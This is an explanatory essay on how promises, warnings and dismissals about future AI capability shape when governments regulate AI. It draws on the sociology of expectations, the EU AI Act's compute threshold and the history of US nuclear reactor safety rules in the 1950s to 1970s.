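# How expectations about future AI capability affect when states regulate AI

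## What is a promissory capability narrative?

A capability narrative is a public account of what artificial intelligence (AI) will be able to do, and roughly by when, that someone uses to argue for acting or not acting now. Governments hear such accounts from companies, researchers, campaigners and their own officials, and rely partly on them when deciding whether to pass laws about AI soon, later or not at all. Ursula von der Leyen (2025), who heads the European Commission, the body that proposes European Union (EU) laws, gave one such account on 20 May 2025 in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*. She recalled that when the EU negotiated its current budget, people thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already next year," she said, and concluded that the next budget had to be less rigid.

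The statement has all the parts of a capability narrative: an ability (something close to human reasoning), a date (the next year) and a decision for the audience to take now (loosen the budget). It is also promissory, which means that its current authority rests on a future result that nobody can check yet. Some promissory claims come true, some fail, and some are worded so loosely that people still argue about them after the date has passed. "Approach human reasoning" is loose in this way, since von der Leyen gave a year but no test.

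### Promises, warnings and dismissals

A capability narrative can be a promise that great benefits are coming, a warning that great dangers are coming, or a dismissal, which holds that neither is coming soon. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares manifesto-style texts from three camps in the AI debate, and two of those texts illustrate promises and warnings well.

In 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen promised that there is no material problem "that cannot be solved with more technology". He casts regulators as an obstacle to growth, which implies that states should leave AI alone. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute warn that superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people across most intellectual work, "will be able to destroy us". They call for an international effort to halt AI development or regulate it strictly before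 it becomes unmanageable.

Andreessen and the institute disagree about almost everything, but both assume that AI will become enormously powerful. Such agreement is common in debates about new technology, because larger claims about what a technology can do also give people more to fear. *Hope Against Hype* (Brown, 2003), a study of biotechnology, described risk and opportunity as two sides of the same exaggerated expectation, each inflating the other.

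A dismissal rejects the premise that promises and warnings share. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, described artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people across most intellectual work, as "lacking clear definition or technical feasibility". Calling AGI infeasible is also a claim about what AI will be able to do, and in 2025 it was no easier to check than the promise it rejected. Dismissals sound more sober than promises and warnings, but they deserve the same scrutiny.

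The third camp that Oldenburg and Papyshev studied is a less clear case. The Distributed AI Research Institute and the critical scholars around it focus on present harms, such as surveillance, the exploitation of workers and racial bias, rather than distant futures. They say less about how capable AI will become than about which problems deserve legislators' attention. They also favour regulation, so not everyone who doubts the grand forecasts wants governments to wait. Such a person may conclude either that there is no hurry or that the law should deal with the systems already in use.

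The comparison covers one text per camp. It shows what influential people wrote, but not whether any legislator acted on it. Oldenburg and Papyshev state that critical scholarship has informed the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, but they conclude from the comparison only that such narratives have the potential to enter policy-making.

### The sociology of expectations

The sociology of expectations, a field that began well before the current interest in AI, studies how claims about a technology's future affect money, research and policy in the present. Van Lente's (1993) doctoral thesis at the University of Twente, *Promising technology*, followed expectations at three scales. Inside AKZO, they shaped one project's research agenda and protected it. In membrane technology, a community formed around the promise of something that did not yet exist. The largest case was the worldwide race to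 build high-definition television. At every scale, van Lente found that promises turned into requirements. Once enough people had accepted that a thing could exist, others became obliged to help create it. This process is now known as the promise-requirement cycle.

In 2002, researchers set up the Expectations Network, which describes its aims in *About the network*. A year later, *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) argued that scholars should move "from looking into the future to looking at the future". For animal-to-human transplants, this means asking who says they will work, who believes it, and what the believers then do with their money and votes, rather than asking whether the transplants will work. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) became the field's standard statement.

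The field's main claim is that statements about the future change what people do in the present, whether or not the statements come true. Animal-to-human transplantation in Britain is a good test because the promise failed. In the mid to late 1990s, researchers were trying to overcome the body's rejection of animal organs, hoping for a limitless supply. The experiments on primates ranked among the most severe that British law allowed, and Brown reports that supporters justified them by the size of the expected benefit. A member of the body that oversaw the research recalled that success had seemed "just around the corner". But the animal results stayed poor, the drug company Novartis abruptly withdrew its funding from the British firm Imutran, and the research became marginal. By then, regulators had already given their permission and the primates had died.

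The regulators were interviewed after the collapse, and one admitted to "being wise after the event". Brown and Michael note that people tend to revise their memory of old expectations to fit how things turned out. The interviews are good evidence that the regulators considered the promise, but weaker evidence of how much weight they gave it relative to other considerations.

In other cases, making a claim helps it come true. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), a study of how AI companies write about AGI, summarises how promising a technology attracts investment, talent and legitimacy, which make the promise easier to keep. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) describes the same loop in the AI industry. Investors expect future productivity, so they pay for infrastructure, which makes more capable systems possible, and the prospect of further productivity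 attracts more investment. The paper concludes that governing AI has to include governing expectations about AI. The loop has limits, however. Brown and Michael insist on keeping a representation of the future apart from the events themselves, because "the past is littered with failed futures". Transplant surgeons also had money and legitimacy, but these did not guarantee that their promises would come true.

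Shared expectations affect lawmakers most by changing what seems urgent. In *Socio-technical futures and the governance of innovation processes* (2019), the introduction to a special issue of the journal *Futures*, Konrad and Böhle argue that these expectations determine in advance which developments people regard as urgent, possible or inevitable. A legislature that sees a technology as inevitable will ask how to adapt to it and may never consider whether to allow it.

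### Expectation, hype and forecast

People use these three words loosely, and the differences between them matter when the question is how far to trust a claim.

An expectation is any view of a technology's future that people share and act on, whether or not anyone has written it down. An engineer who builds a prototype is acting on one, and so is an official who designs a funding programme around a field's prospects.

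Hype is an expectation that its promoters have inflated. Brown explains that this inflation is almost unavoidable because a new field competes with others for investors, patients and regulators, and modest promises win too few of them. As problems mount, promoters have to promote the field even harder to keep their allies, until they can't sustain the effort and support quickly collapses. This often harms people other than the promoters. Many Icelanders bought shares in DeCode, a company with commercial rights to the nation's genetic register, because of talk about its potential, and the shares then fell to less than a tenth of their original value.

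Only hindsight separates hype from a bold expectation that was right, so calling a claim hype today is itself a prediction. Belsunces Gonçalves tries to avoid this problem with the idea of "deep hype", a promise of sweeping transformation set so far in an undefined future that nobody can verify it now. Deep hype can hold attention and investment for much longer than ordinary hype, which eventually meets a disappointing result. The idea fits undated talk of AGI, but it fits poorly when a speaker says "next year", because that claim can soon be checked and may prove right.

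A forecast states an outcome with a date or probability and rests on a method that others can examine. Anyone can later check its accuracy. Experts may produce one by extending a trend or by polling specialists in several rounds. But forecasts are built from expectations, and they become expectations again when politicians repeat them without the method. In February 2025, von der Leyen said in Paris, in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, that "some expect" models close to human reasoning within a year. In her budget speech that May, she replaced "some" with "we".

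Fields also differ in how much forecasting they do. In *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy*, Borup and Konrad (2004) contrasted the energy sector, where strategy departments and scenario units forecast professionally, with nanotechnology, which then relied largely on what they called "golden" promises.

The term "sociotechnical imaginary" also recurs in this literature. *Shaping the future* (Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne, 2025), which traces the concept from its origin in 2009, describes it as a vision of a desirable future that a group shares, that its institutions keep stable, and that its members believe science and technology can bring about. A capability narrative is one of the specific claims that make this broad vision believable.

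### What "when to regulate" covers

The timing of a law involves several dates, and they can move separately.

1. **Agenda.** A minister, a committee or a parliament begins to treat a subject as one that may need a law. Many subjects stay at this stage for years, and some never leave it.
2. **Adoption.** The legislature passes the law.
3. **Application date.** The law's duties begin to bind. This may be years after adoption, and a single law can set different dates for different duties.
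4. **Enforcement.** An authority starts to inspect, investigate and fine. A law can apply for a long time before anyone enforces it, for instance because the authority has no staff yet.
5. **Postponement or repeal.** The legislature moves an application date back, or removes the law altogether.

A capability narrative may affect one of these dates without affecting the others. For example, a warning might lead a legislature to adopt a law early, and a promise might then persuade it to delay when the law becomes binding. A country can therefore be among the first to legislate but among the last to have working rules. Saying that one government regulated "before" another is ambiguous unless the date is specified.

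### The Collingridge dilemma

The timing of regulation matters because governments often cannot wait until a technology's effects are plain and then act. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, it is possible to control it, but people do not know enough about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

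The motor car was easier to restrict before the harm from its exhaust was understood. In May 1906, according to Hansard (1906), the official record of debates, a British member of parliament passed on complaints about dust from farmers in Cheshire, and the minister, John Burns, replied that he was sending similar complaints to the Royal Commission on Motor Cars. Two years later, another member asked Burns to consider banning from public highways any car capable of more than fifteen miles an hour on the level, because fast cars stirred up dust and broke up the road surface (Hansard, 1908). Cars were still few, and parliament could have imposed the ban, but it would have held back the car over a nuisance that tarred roads later dealt with. Exhaust pollution became a serious concern only much later, when there were millions of cars on the road. By then drivers, manufacturers and whole cities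 depended on cars, and governments spent decades reducing the pollution.

Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes a dilemma in which people learn about a technology by using it, but its use also creates people with a stake in its survival. Parson thinks the dilemma is real but less crippling than its starkest form suggests. Controls on car pollution, for example, came late, but they did come. Regulators have done well when a technology is new but causes harm in a familiar way, since even a novel engine emits pollutants that chemists already understand. They have had more trouble with harms that arise in a new way, harms that depend on how people and politicians respond, and capabilities that are diffuse and weakly defined. General-purpose AI arguably fits all three descriptions, which suggests that the dilemma is harsher for AI than for cars.

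*The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes two common ways out of the Collingridge dilemma, which are keeping regulation flexible enough to change as understanding grows and trying to predict early how the technology might develop. A government that chooses prediction needs an account of what the technology will be able to do, and for AI that means relying on capability narratives. Collingridge's own remedies lean towards flexibility. In Genus and Stirling's account, they include keeping several technical options open and making systems tolerant of error. Collingridge also favoured many small units over a few very large ones, because they make it easier to change course when a mistake comes to light, including one that nobody predicted.

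## How can a claim about the future change the date of a law?

A claim about future AI changes the date of a law only if people treat it as a reason to act or to wait. In their study of membrane technology, Van Lente and Arie Rip worked out how a claim becomes a reason to act. Engineers use membranes, thin barriers that let only some substances through, to separate liquids and gases. The name "membrane technology" existed before most of the field did, and researchers developed the rest afterwards.

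### From promise to requirement

The promise-requirement cycle starts with a loose picture of what a technology might do. If enough people accept the picture as a promise, they start treating it as a task rather than a description to check later. Researchers and their sponsors then have to specify what the technology must be able to do. This requirement justifies a protected space, meaning money and projects that do not have to produce returns right away. The results lead to a revised promise, and the cycle begins again. Each round may narrow the gap between the promise and the working technology, though some rounds do not.

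Promises about a technology can create obligations for legislators. *On the economics of techno-scientific promises* (Joly, 2010) lists adapted regulations, finance and willing users among the things a large new technology needs. Once a parliament has accepted the promise, a rule that slows the technology looks like a failure to do its part. Promises also create obligations for the people who make them. According to *Umbrella Terms as Mediators in the Governance of emerging Science and Technology* (Rip and Voß, 2013), broad names such as "nanotechnology" bring money into a field but also put its researchers under pressure to show their work is relevant.

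Joly explains that promoters win acceptance partly by claiming urgency. In 2006 an expert group told the European Commission that Europe could still prosper through research if its leaders acted "before it is too late". A senior US commerce official made a moral version of the claim in December 2004, telling a conference that "it would be unethical, in my view, to attempt to halt" progress in nanotechnology. Anyone who asks for more time is then held responsible for patients who might have been cured. In France, opponents of genetically modified crops were accused of keeping treatment from children with cystic fibrosis, because one modified maize produced an enzyme meant for such patients. The treatment later turned out to be available by other means.

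Promoters also claim that a technology is inevitable, often by presenting a trend as a law of nature. Joly's example is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The name suggests that nobody can escape the trend, although it continues only if companies spend enough to continue it. Joly describes how several options give way to one promise, which creates requirements that come to look like necessities. Options that nobody funds early on die out, so there may really be few alternatives left by the time a parliament debates the issue. Joly and Le Renard (2021), who studied genetics and nuclear energy, likewise describe promises as devices that make a new technology seem necessary.

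The belief that AI is urgent and inevitable can lead to an early law, a late one or none. The literature suggests six ways in which claims about future AI capability could affect the date of a law, and a later section examines whether this happens in practice.

### A closing window

A warning speeds up a law when it includes both an approximate date for a harm and a claim that the harm cannot be prevented after that date. Legislators can then count backwards from the date. Suppose the harm is expected by 2032, a law takes three years to pass, and its duties take effect two years later. Drafting has to start by 2027, even if nobody has yet seen the harm. If a new forecast moves the date to 2029, drafting should have started in 2024, so legislators have a reason to use something faster than an ordinary law, such as an emergency power or a halt to development.

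The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's text follows this pattern, describing a narrow window for international action, after which people will be unable to regain control. Oldenburg and Papyshev compared this text with two others and found that those also present the future as fixed unless people quickly adopt the remedy on offer. For Andreessen the remedy is to free the market, so he uses urgency to argue against regulation.

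Their reading of the third text is less convincing. The Distributed AI Research Institute explicitly rejects the idea that any technology is inevitable. The prediction that inequality will persist unless people organise against it is much weaker than the prediction that humanity will probably lose control of its machines.

### Falling behind a rival

A promise of national advantage from AI usually slows regulation. If the first country to build very capable AI will gain lasting economic and military power, and a rival is close behind, any time domestic companies lose to a safety rule seems to help the rival. A minister can agree that the rule would protect people and still want to postpone it until the race is won, even though nobody can say when that will be.

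Boine (2026), in *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy*, a law review essay built on case studies, traces the idea of an AI race between the United States and China to AlphaGo's victories at the board game Go. AlphaGo, a program from the Google-owned company DeepMind, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 and the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in China in May 2017. Two months later the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The investor Kai-Fu Lee called the matches China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans into a space programme in 1957. American commentators took up the comparison, and in 2021 a commission set up by Congress complained that the Go result had "shocked other nations into action" but not the United States. Boine argues that this Cold War story made export controls seem natural and cooperation on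 AI safety seem naive.

The dates support the story less well than Boine suggests. Chinese officials had probably begun drafting the national plan before the match, which took place only two months before the plan was published. Canada had published its AI strategy that March, without any Sputnik moment.

People who believe the race narrative want to delay rules on their own country's companies, but they want subsidies and export controls early. The 2021 commission also warned that the United States depended on chips made in Taiwan, and the following year Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act, with $52 billion in subsidies for domestic chip factories.

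### A law that looks out of date in advance

A long gap between a law's first draft and its application date can make a warning urgent, but it can also make the law look pointless. If the gap is five years and the technology changes completely every two, the law will govern systems that hardly anyone still uses. Legislators who expect this may decide to wait until the technology settles. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that promoters of AGI encourage this attitude by presenting regulation as obsolete.

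The EU's AI Act gave the argument some support. Boine recounts that when the European Commission laid the law's foundations in 2020, officials were thinking of systems with a set purpose, such as software that screens job applicants or recognises faces. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the bill was still going through the legislature. ChatGPT could write, answer questions and produce code on almost any subject, and it fitted none of the bill's categories. Boine adds that the Collingridge dilemma assumes lawmakers at least know what they are regulating, but people have used the term "AI" since the 1950s for technologies that share little except the name.

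European negotiators added rules for general-purpose models to the AI Act instead of waiting, and they based part of these rules on a forecast. In January 2020, researchers at OpenAI had described scaling laws, which relate a language model's performance to its size, its training data and the amount of computation used to train it. Each tenfold increase in computation cuts the model's prediction error by roughly the same proportion. Researchers who feared that AGI could threaten humanity inferred that more computation would bring more capability and therefore more risk. They proposed a compute threshold, a legal limit based on the number of calculations used to train a model. The final Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

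The expectation of rapid change sped up the drafting in this case because some experts believed the change was predictable enough to write into law. But the rule covers only the danger the forecast described. Boine points to companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance, and links one to the suicide of a 14-year-old. These chatbots can be dangerous even when they run on fairly small models, far below the threshold, because the danger comes from how they are designed to hold a user's attention.

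The argument for waiting, that AI is changing too fast for a law, applies equally well every year. Unless its supporters explain what a settled technology would look like, they have not proposed a date for the law.

### A dismissal

Dismissing warnings about dangerous AI slows down anticipatory laws, which target harms that people expect but have rarely or never seen. If legislators believe the warnings are only a sales pitch, they see nothing for the law to prevent and can spend their time on something else.

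Sceptics can point to expert opinion. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, cited a survey published in 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76 per cent of nearly five hundred AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The finding is weak support for delaying regulation, because the question concerned one method and one disputed endpoint. A system well short of AGI can still help someone break into a computer network. Models have also become far more capable since the survey.

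The institute itself wants governments to act sooner. It complains that talk of AGI gives them an excuse to "sit on their hands" while existing systems already affect their citizens. If it is right, lower expectations of AGI would lead governments to regulate those systems sooner.

### Promoters as the experts

The people who build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, know things about them that outsiders do not. A minister who wants to know what these models will be able to do in three years would naturally ask the companies that build them. A minister who accepts their forecast may also accept that only they know enough to set the rules, and settle for voluntary commitments. The state then passes a binding law only after those commitments have visibly failed.

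Barkett, in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, studied how company leaders acquire this kind of authority. The study is a close reading of two essays from autumn 2024, one of about a thousand words by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and one of about ten thousand by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Barkett found four moves in both:

- The author keeps a distance from hype and then makes sweeping predictions. Amodei criticises leaders who talk like prophets, but goes on to predict the defeat of most diseases and a doubling of the human lifespan.
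- The author presents powerful AI as the next stage of history, rather than as the result of decisions by companies and investors.
- The author admits that there are risks, but the optimistic conclusion stays the same. Altman's general admission takes one sentence.
- The author describes a future that seems to need companies like his, without mentioning competitors, revenue or investors.

Barkett connects this with Ferretti's 2021 argument that governments had left too much of AI governance to the companies because the companies had presented themselves as the only ones with enough technical knowledge. A close reading of two essays cannot show that any official believed them, as Barkett acknowledges. Barkett attributes the essays' resemblance largely to the two companies' shared position, but some of it may come from a shared background, since Amodei worked at OpenAI before he co-founded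 Anthropic.

Joly describes a similar bargain in earlier technologies, in which promoters offer the public the benefits in return for being left to work without much interference. In the late nineteenth century, American electrical engineers dismissed public fears of electricity as naive and thought it was their job to teach people what to expect from it.

Relying on experts can also speed up a law. The EU's negotiators were short of time in 2023, and the people who had followed the AI companies most closely could offer them a ready-made measure of risk.

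### A missed forecast

When a dated forecast fails publicly, people may also trust later forecasts less. In Joly's example, scholars and the US Food and Drug Administration began to question the promise of biotechnology as a whole after gene therapy failed to deliver the expected results. Failed warnings may have the same effect, although this is only indirect evidence because the case concerns a promise, not a warning. A legislator who remembers a disaster that was predicted for 2025 and didn't happen may discount a warning about 2030 and delay the proposed law, even if the new warning comes from different people with better evidence. That distrust can be undeserved, since some warnings look mistaken only because people heeded them and prevented the harm.

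The idea of deep hype helps explain why vague forecasts escape this penalty. Belsunces Gonçalves drew on statements and documents from leading promoters of AGI and sorted the uncertainties around it into two groups. Some concern AGI itself, including what it is, what it will be used for and when it will arrive. Others concern its possible effects on the economy, geopolitics, human survival and other matters. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that both kinds help keep the promise of AGI alive. The paper is a theoretical argument built on selected statements, and it assumes from the start that AGI is infeasible, so it can't be used to distinguish an empty promise from an early one. But it does identify an incentive to be vague, since forecasters who name neither a date nor a test can repeat the same claim for years without the reputational risk that comes with naming them.

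The consultancy Gartner's "hype cycle" makes failure even easier to excuse. It shows new technologies passing through inflated expectations and disappointment before they recover. Joly objects that this makes disappointment look natural, so nobody is held responsible for the promise that caused it.

### One forecast, opposite conclusions

Suppose three people all expect AI to outperform most human experts by 2030. A safety campaigner wants a law now, because it has to be in force before such systems exist. An industry minister wants no new rules, because another country might build them first. The official who would draft the law wants to wait, because any definition written today will be wrong by 2030. They disagree about what a law can achieve and what rivals will do, and more accurate forecasting would not settle either question.

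Governments have drawn different conclusions from similar claims about AI. Bareis and Katzenbach (2022), as summarised by Oldenburg and Papyshev, compared policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four countries presented AI as inevitable and disruptive, but their plans differed with their politics, economies and cultures.

A warning meant to slow AI down can even strengthen the case for racing to build it. The AI Now Institute argues that people who describe AI as a threat to human survival also make it sound immensely powerful, which feeds the belief that the United States must keep it from China. The institute connects this belief with increasingly aggressive export controls.

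Promoters also change their description of a technology to suit the audience. Joly observes that they tell investors, policymakers and patent offices that it is brand new, and tell people who worry about it that it is nothing unusual. The first description helps win public money, and the second suggests that existing law is enough. People who hear both tend to lose trust in the promoters.

### When the warning is sincere

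Boine rejects the simple view that company staff predict dangerous AI only to raise money or keep regulators away. OpenAI's founders set it up to build AGI, and Boine reports that most of its early staff sincerely believed in that mission. Their conviction helped them reach results most people had thought impossible. Barkett also regards the gap between Amodei's modest opening and his grand predictions as "not evidence of bad faith".

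Neither the sincerity nor the financial interest of the person giving a warning shows whether it is accurate. Company staff often test models months before outsiders can use them, so their view of the near future may rest on results that nobody else has seen and that an analysis of public essays cannot detect.

Barkett judges an author's reservations by whether they narrow the claims that follow, and applies this test to Amodei, who discusses five factors that limit how quickly AI could speed up science, including the pace of physical experiments and the need for data. Barkett accepts that this is a real analytical effort but concludes that it serves to make the predictions look carefully reasoned. If forecasters are treated as prophets when they omit limits and as more persuasive when they state them, it is hard to see what a well-founded forecast could look like. A legislator judging a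 warning from inside a company needs the test results behind it and a record of the same people's earlier forecasts.

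## How did the promise of cheap atomic power affect the timing of reactor safety rules?

In the 1950s, most of the Americans who knew how a nuclear reactor might fail worked for or advised the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a federal agency. In 1954, before any American company had built a power reactor, Congress made the AEC responsible for both promoting reactors and regulating their safety. The promise of atomic power therefore brought a safety law unusually early. But the law made the industry's growth a goal alongside safety, and for the next twenty years the AEC often let companies build first and answer safety questions later.

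### The Atomic Energy Acts

Grand promises about atomic power began within months of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) recounts that *Newsweek* reported ideas for atomic cars, small power plants for individual homes, and tiny generators wired into clothing to keep people warm in winter. Congress nevertheless kept the technology under government control. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 barred companies from using it commercially and imposed secrecy rules that kept most of the data from them.

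By 1954 Congress was ready to open atomic power to private companies, mainly because officials worried that Britain or the Soviet Union would develop it first. Thomas Murray, one of the five AEC commissioners, spoke in 1953 of a "nuclear power race" and warned that "power hungry countries" would drift towards the Soviet Union if the Soviets won. President Eisenhower, alarmed by the first Soviet hydrogen device, also wanted to show that the atom had peaceful uses. The country was not short of electricity, and forecasts gave atomic power an important role eventually but not immediately.

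Fear of a rival usually delays regulation, but here it hastened a law. The 1946 act had shut out private industry, so utilities, unlike today's AI companies, could not enter the field until Congress gave them permission. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 mainly gave that permission, and it made a private nuclear industry "an urgent national goal" (Walker 2000, *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946-1999*). In the same act, Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to protect the public from radiation while promoting commercial reactors and continuing to make weapons. Walker and Wellock, both historians at the agency that later took over the AEC's safety work, judge that these jobs proved incompatible within a single agency.

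### "Too cheap to meter"

The most famous promise about atomic power can't have caused the 1954 act, because it came afterwards. On 16 September, less than three weeks after Eisenhower signed the act, AEC chairman Lewis Strauss told a meeting of science writers that "our children will enjoy in their homes electrical energy too cheap to meter". He also predicted an end to great famines and much longer lives.

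Strauss did not name the source of this electricity. In 1980 the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, argued that he had meant fusion, which joins light atoms, rather than fission, which splits heavy ones and drives every commercial reactor. The AEC had a secret fusion programme at the time, which Strauss could not mention. The historian Thomas Wellock examined this theory in the NRC's *Too Cheap to Meter* and found nothing in Strauss's papers to support it. The speech dealt with fission. A few days later, when radio reporters asked about "commercial power from atomic piles" (an old name for reactors), Strauss replied that the day of unmetered power might be "close at hand". When he revealed the fusion programme in August 1955, he called fusion power a very long-range prospect.

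The evidence therefore suggests that Strauss meant fission, but it doesn't show that his remark influenced policy. He had told the same audience that "a serious governmental body ought not to indulge in predictions" and that he was speaking only for himself. The power industry disliked the phrase. The president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating called it a myth, since fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill, and the magazine *Electrical World* called it a delusion. Utility executives expected nuclear plants to cost much more than coal plants. The rules were influenced more by the modest promise that atomic power would become competitive in time, and by the claim that America had to lead the world in it.

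### Permits before answers

The AEC wrote its first safety rules quickly. It published draft radiation limits in 1955 and put them into force in 1957, following the recommendations of an independent expert committee. But it was determined not to burden the industry. Commissioner Willard Libby said in 1955 that the great danger was that atomic power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation", and Walker and Wellock describe this as a common opinion at the AEC.

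The AEC licensed reactors in two steps. A company first applied for a construction permit, which required "reasonable assurance" that the plant could run safely but no final technical data. After building the plant, it applied for a licence to load fuel and start operating, and by then it was supposed to have settled any remaining safety questions. This arrangement was reasonable because nobody could have written detailed standards for every reactor design in 1955. Engineers did not yet know how years of radiation would affect the metal in a reactor, or which design would work best. But the AEC would have to decide on the operating licence after a company had already spent millions of dollars, which made refusal harder, as the Collingridge dilemma predicts.

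### The Fermi reactor

In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build the Enrico Fermi reactor on the shore of Lake Erie, within thirty miles of both Detroit and Toledo. It was a fast breeder, designed to produce more fuel than it consumes, and was far more complex than the water-cooled designs engineers knew. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a panel of outside experts, told the AEC privately that there was "insufficient information" to be sure the reactor could run there without danger to the public. The panel also doubted that the company could answer its questions on schedule and asked for more experiments.

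The AEC was under pressure to show progress. Two Democrats in Congress, Chet Holifield and Albert Gore, wanted the government to build six pilot plants itself because they believed the country was falling behind Britain and the Soviet Union. Strauss wanted private companies to build the plants. "We are not engaged in a kilowatt race," he said in a speech reported in the N.Z. Press Association's *Development of Atom Power* in June 1956. But that position left him dependent on private projects like the one near Detroit.

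The same month, a congressman suggested to Strauss that the company did not intend to build its reactor. Strauss answered that the company would break ground on 8 August and that he would attend the ceremony, although the AEC had not yet decided whether to grant a permit. The next day Murray disclosed the ACRS's doubts. The AEC refused to give the ACRS's report to the governor of Michigan. It offered the report to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which supervised the AEC for Congress, only on condition of secrecy, and the committee declined.

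On 2 August 1956 the commissioners approved the permit by three votes to one, with Murray against. They added the word "conditional" to stress that the company still had to resolve the safety questions before it could operate the reactor. Harold Vance, who voted in favour, admitted that the AEC would not ordinarily grant a permit at this stage, but said that waiting "might delay a very important program". This is unusually direct evidence, because an official openly gave the programme's value as a reason to put off a safety decision. There were other reasons for approval too, since the company had agreed to run the tests the ACRS wanted and the AEC's own staff recommended granting the permit.

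The reactor started up in 1963. In October 1966, loose metal blocked the flow of coolant and part of the fuel melted, though no dangerous amount of radiation escaped.

The dispute also produced stricter procedures. Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the Joint Committee, proposed making the ACRS permanent by law, publishing its reports on licences and requiring a public hearing on every reactor application. The AEC opposed all three changes but accepted them because Anderson had attached them to a bill it badly wanted.

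### The accident study and the insurance law

Anderson's bill dealt with insurance. Private insurers would cover each reactor for up to $60 million, more than they offered any other industry, but executives feared an accident could cost far more. Francis McCune of General Electric told the Joint Committee in 1957 that his company would stop work on the Dresden plant in Illinois if Congress did not act.

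At the Joint Committee's request, Brookhaven National Laboratory studied how bad a reactor accident could be and completed its report, WASH-740, in 1957. The researchers assumed that a reactor suddenly lost its cooling water, and that both the emergency cooling and the containment, the sealed building around the reactor, then failed. According to the Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)*, the study estimated up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage. The AEC called the probability "exceedingly low", about one in a million per year of reactor operation. But *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) explains that this figure came from a poll of experts, and that the AEC conceded nobody knew the true probability or ever would.

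In August 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million of government cover to the private $60 million and capped liability at the total of $560 million. Anderson chose the $500 million figure rather arbitrarily, to avoid giving the industry a "blank check". The total would have covered 8 per cent of the property damage in the Brookhaven estimate, although Congress could vote for more after an accident.

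Price-Anderson was an anticipatory law, prompted partly by a warning, but it settled who would pay for a disaster and did little to prevent one. Companies were worried enough about the danger to threaten to stop building reactors without insurance. The AEC strongly supported the bill, but a year earlier it had not considered the danger serious enough to delay the Fermi permit.

The Joint Committee asked for an update of the study in 1964, hoping for more reassuring results. Reactors had become larger, so the estimates rose to 45,000 deaths and $17 billion in damage. A contractor's estimate of the probability implied that a fleet of 1,000 reactors might have two major accidents a year. The AEC did not publish the update.

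### A boom that outran the tests

Few utilities ordered reactors until General Electric made them look cheap. In 1963 it agreed to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed price of $66 million. The company expected to lose money at that price and hoped to create a market, but AEC chairman Glenn Seaborg told President Johnson that the contract was an "economic breakthrough". Westinghouse made similar offers, and the two companies lost hundreds of millions of dollars before they stopped. Utilities bought four reactors in 1965 and 31 in 1967.

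The AEC's regulators could not keep up with their workload, which grew by about 600 per cent between 1965 and 1970 while their staff grew by about 50 per cent. Companies were designing plants of 1,000 megawatts when they had operated none larger than about 200. In 1966 experts reviewing two large plants realised that if the core melted, it might break through the containment, which the AEC had regarded as the last line of defence. Public safety now depended on emergency cooling systems, which flood an overheating core with water, and engineers had barely tested them.

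The promise of a future reactor delayed a safety rule for existing ones by delaying the evidence for it. The AEC had been planning a test reactor for cooling failures since the early 1960s. Weak management and shortages of money held it up, and the AEC diverted funds from it to the fast breeder, which Seaborg said could provide "an essentially unlimited energy supply". Researchers ran small preliminary tests in late 1970 and early 1971. Steam pressure blocked the emergency water, and about 90 per cent of it flowed out through the same break that had drained the coolant. The simulated core was only nine inches long, compared with 144 in a power reactor, so the tests did not prove that real systems would fail. By 1969, before these tests, the AEC had already issued construction permits for 38 reactors larger than Oyster Creek.

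The AEC tried to settle the matter quickly and quietly, and announced interim standards for emergency cooling in June 1971. Critics called for a halt to licensing. In early 1972 the AEC opened public hearings, which took 135 days over a year and a half and filled more than 22,000 pages. The final rule made small but important changes to the interim standards. The hearings damaged the AEC's reputation by revealing that its own experts disagreed about whether the standards were good enough.

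### Separating promotion from safety

While the cooling problem was unresolved, the AEC lost a court case over its slow response to the National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in January 1970 and requires federal agencies to consider how their decisions affect the environment. The AEC put off any such review in licensing cases until March 1971. It then planned to consider environmental issues at hearings only if someone raised them, and to rely on other agencies' assessments. Walker and Wellock conclude that it mainly feared longer delays in licensing. Environmentalists sued over the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, and on 23 July 1971 a federal appeals court held that the AEC's interpretation "makes a mockery of the Act". James Schlesinger, who became chairman that summer, and the other commissioners decided not to appeal. In October he told the industry that the AEC would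 no longer fight the industry's battles and would act as "a referee serving the public interest".

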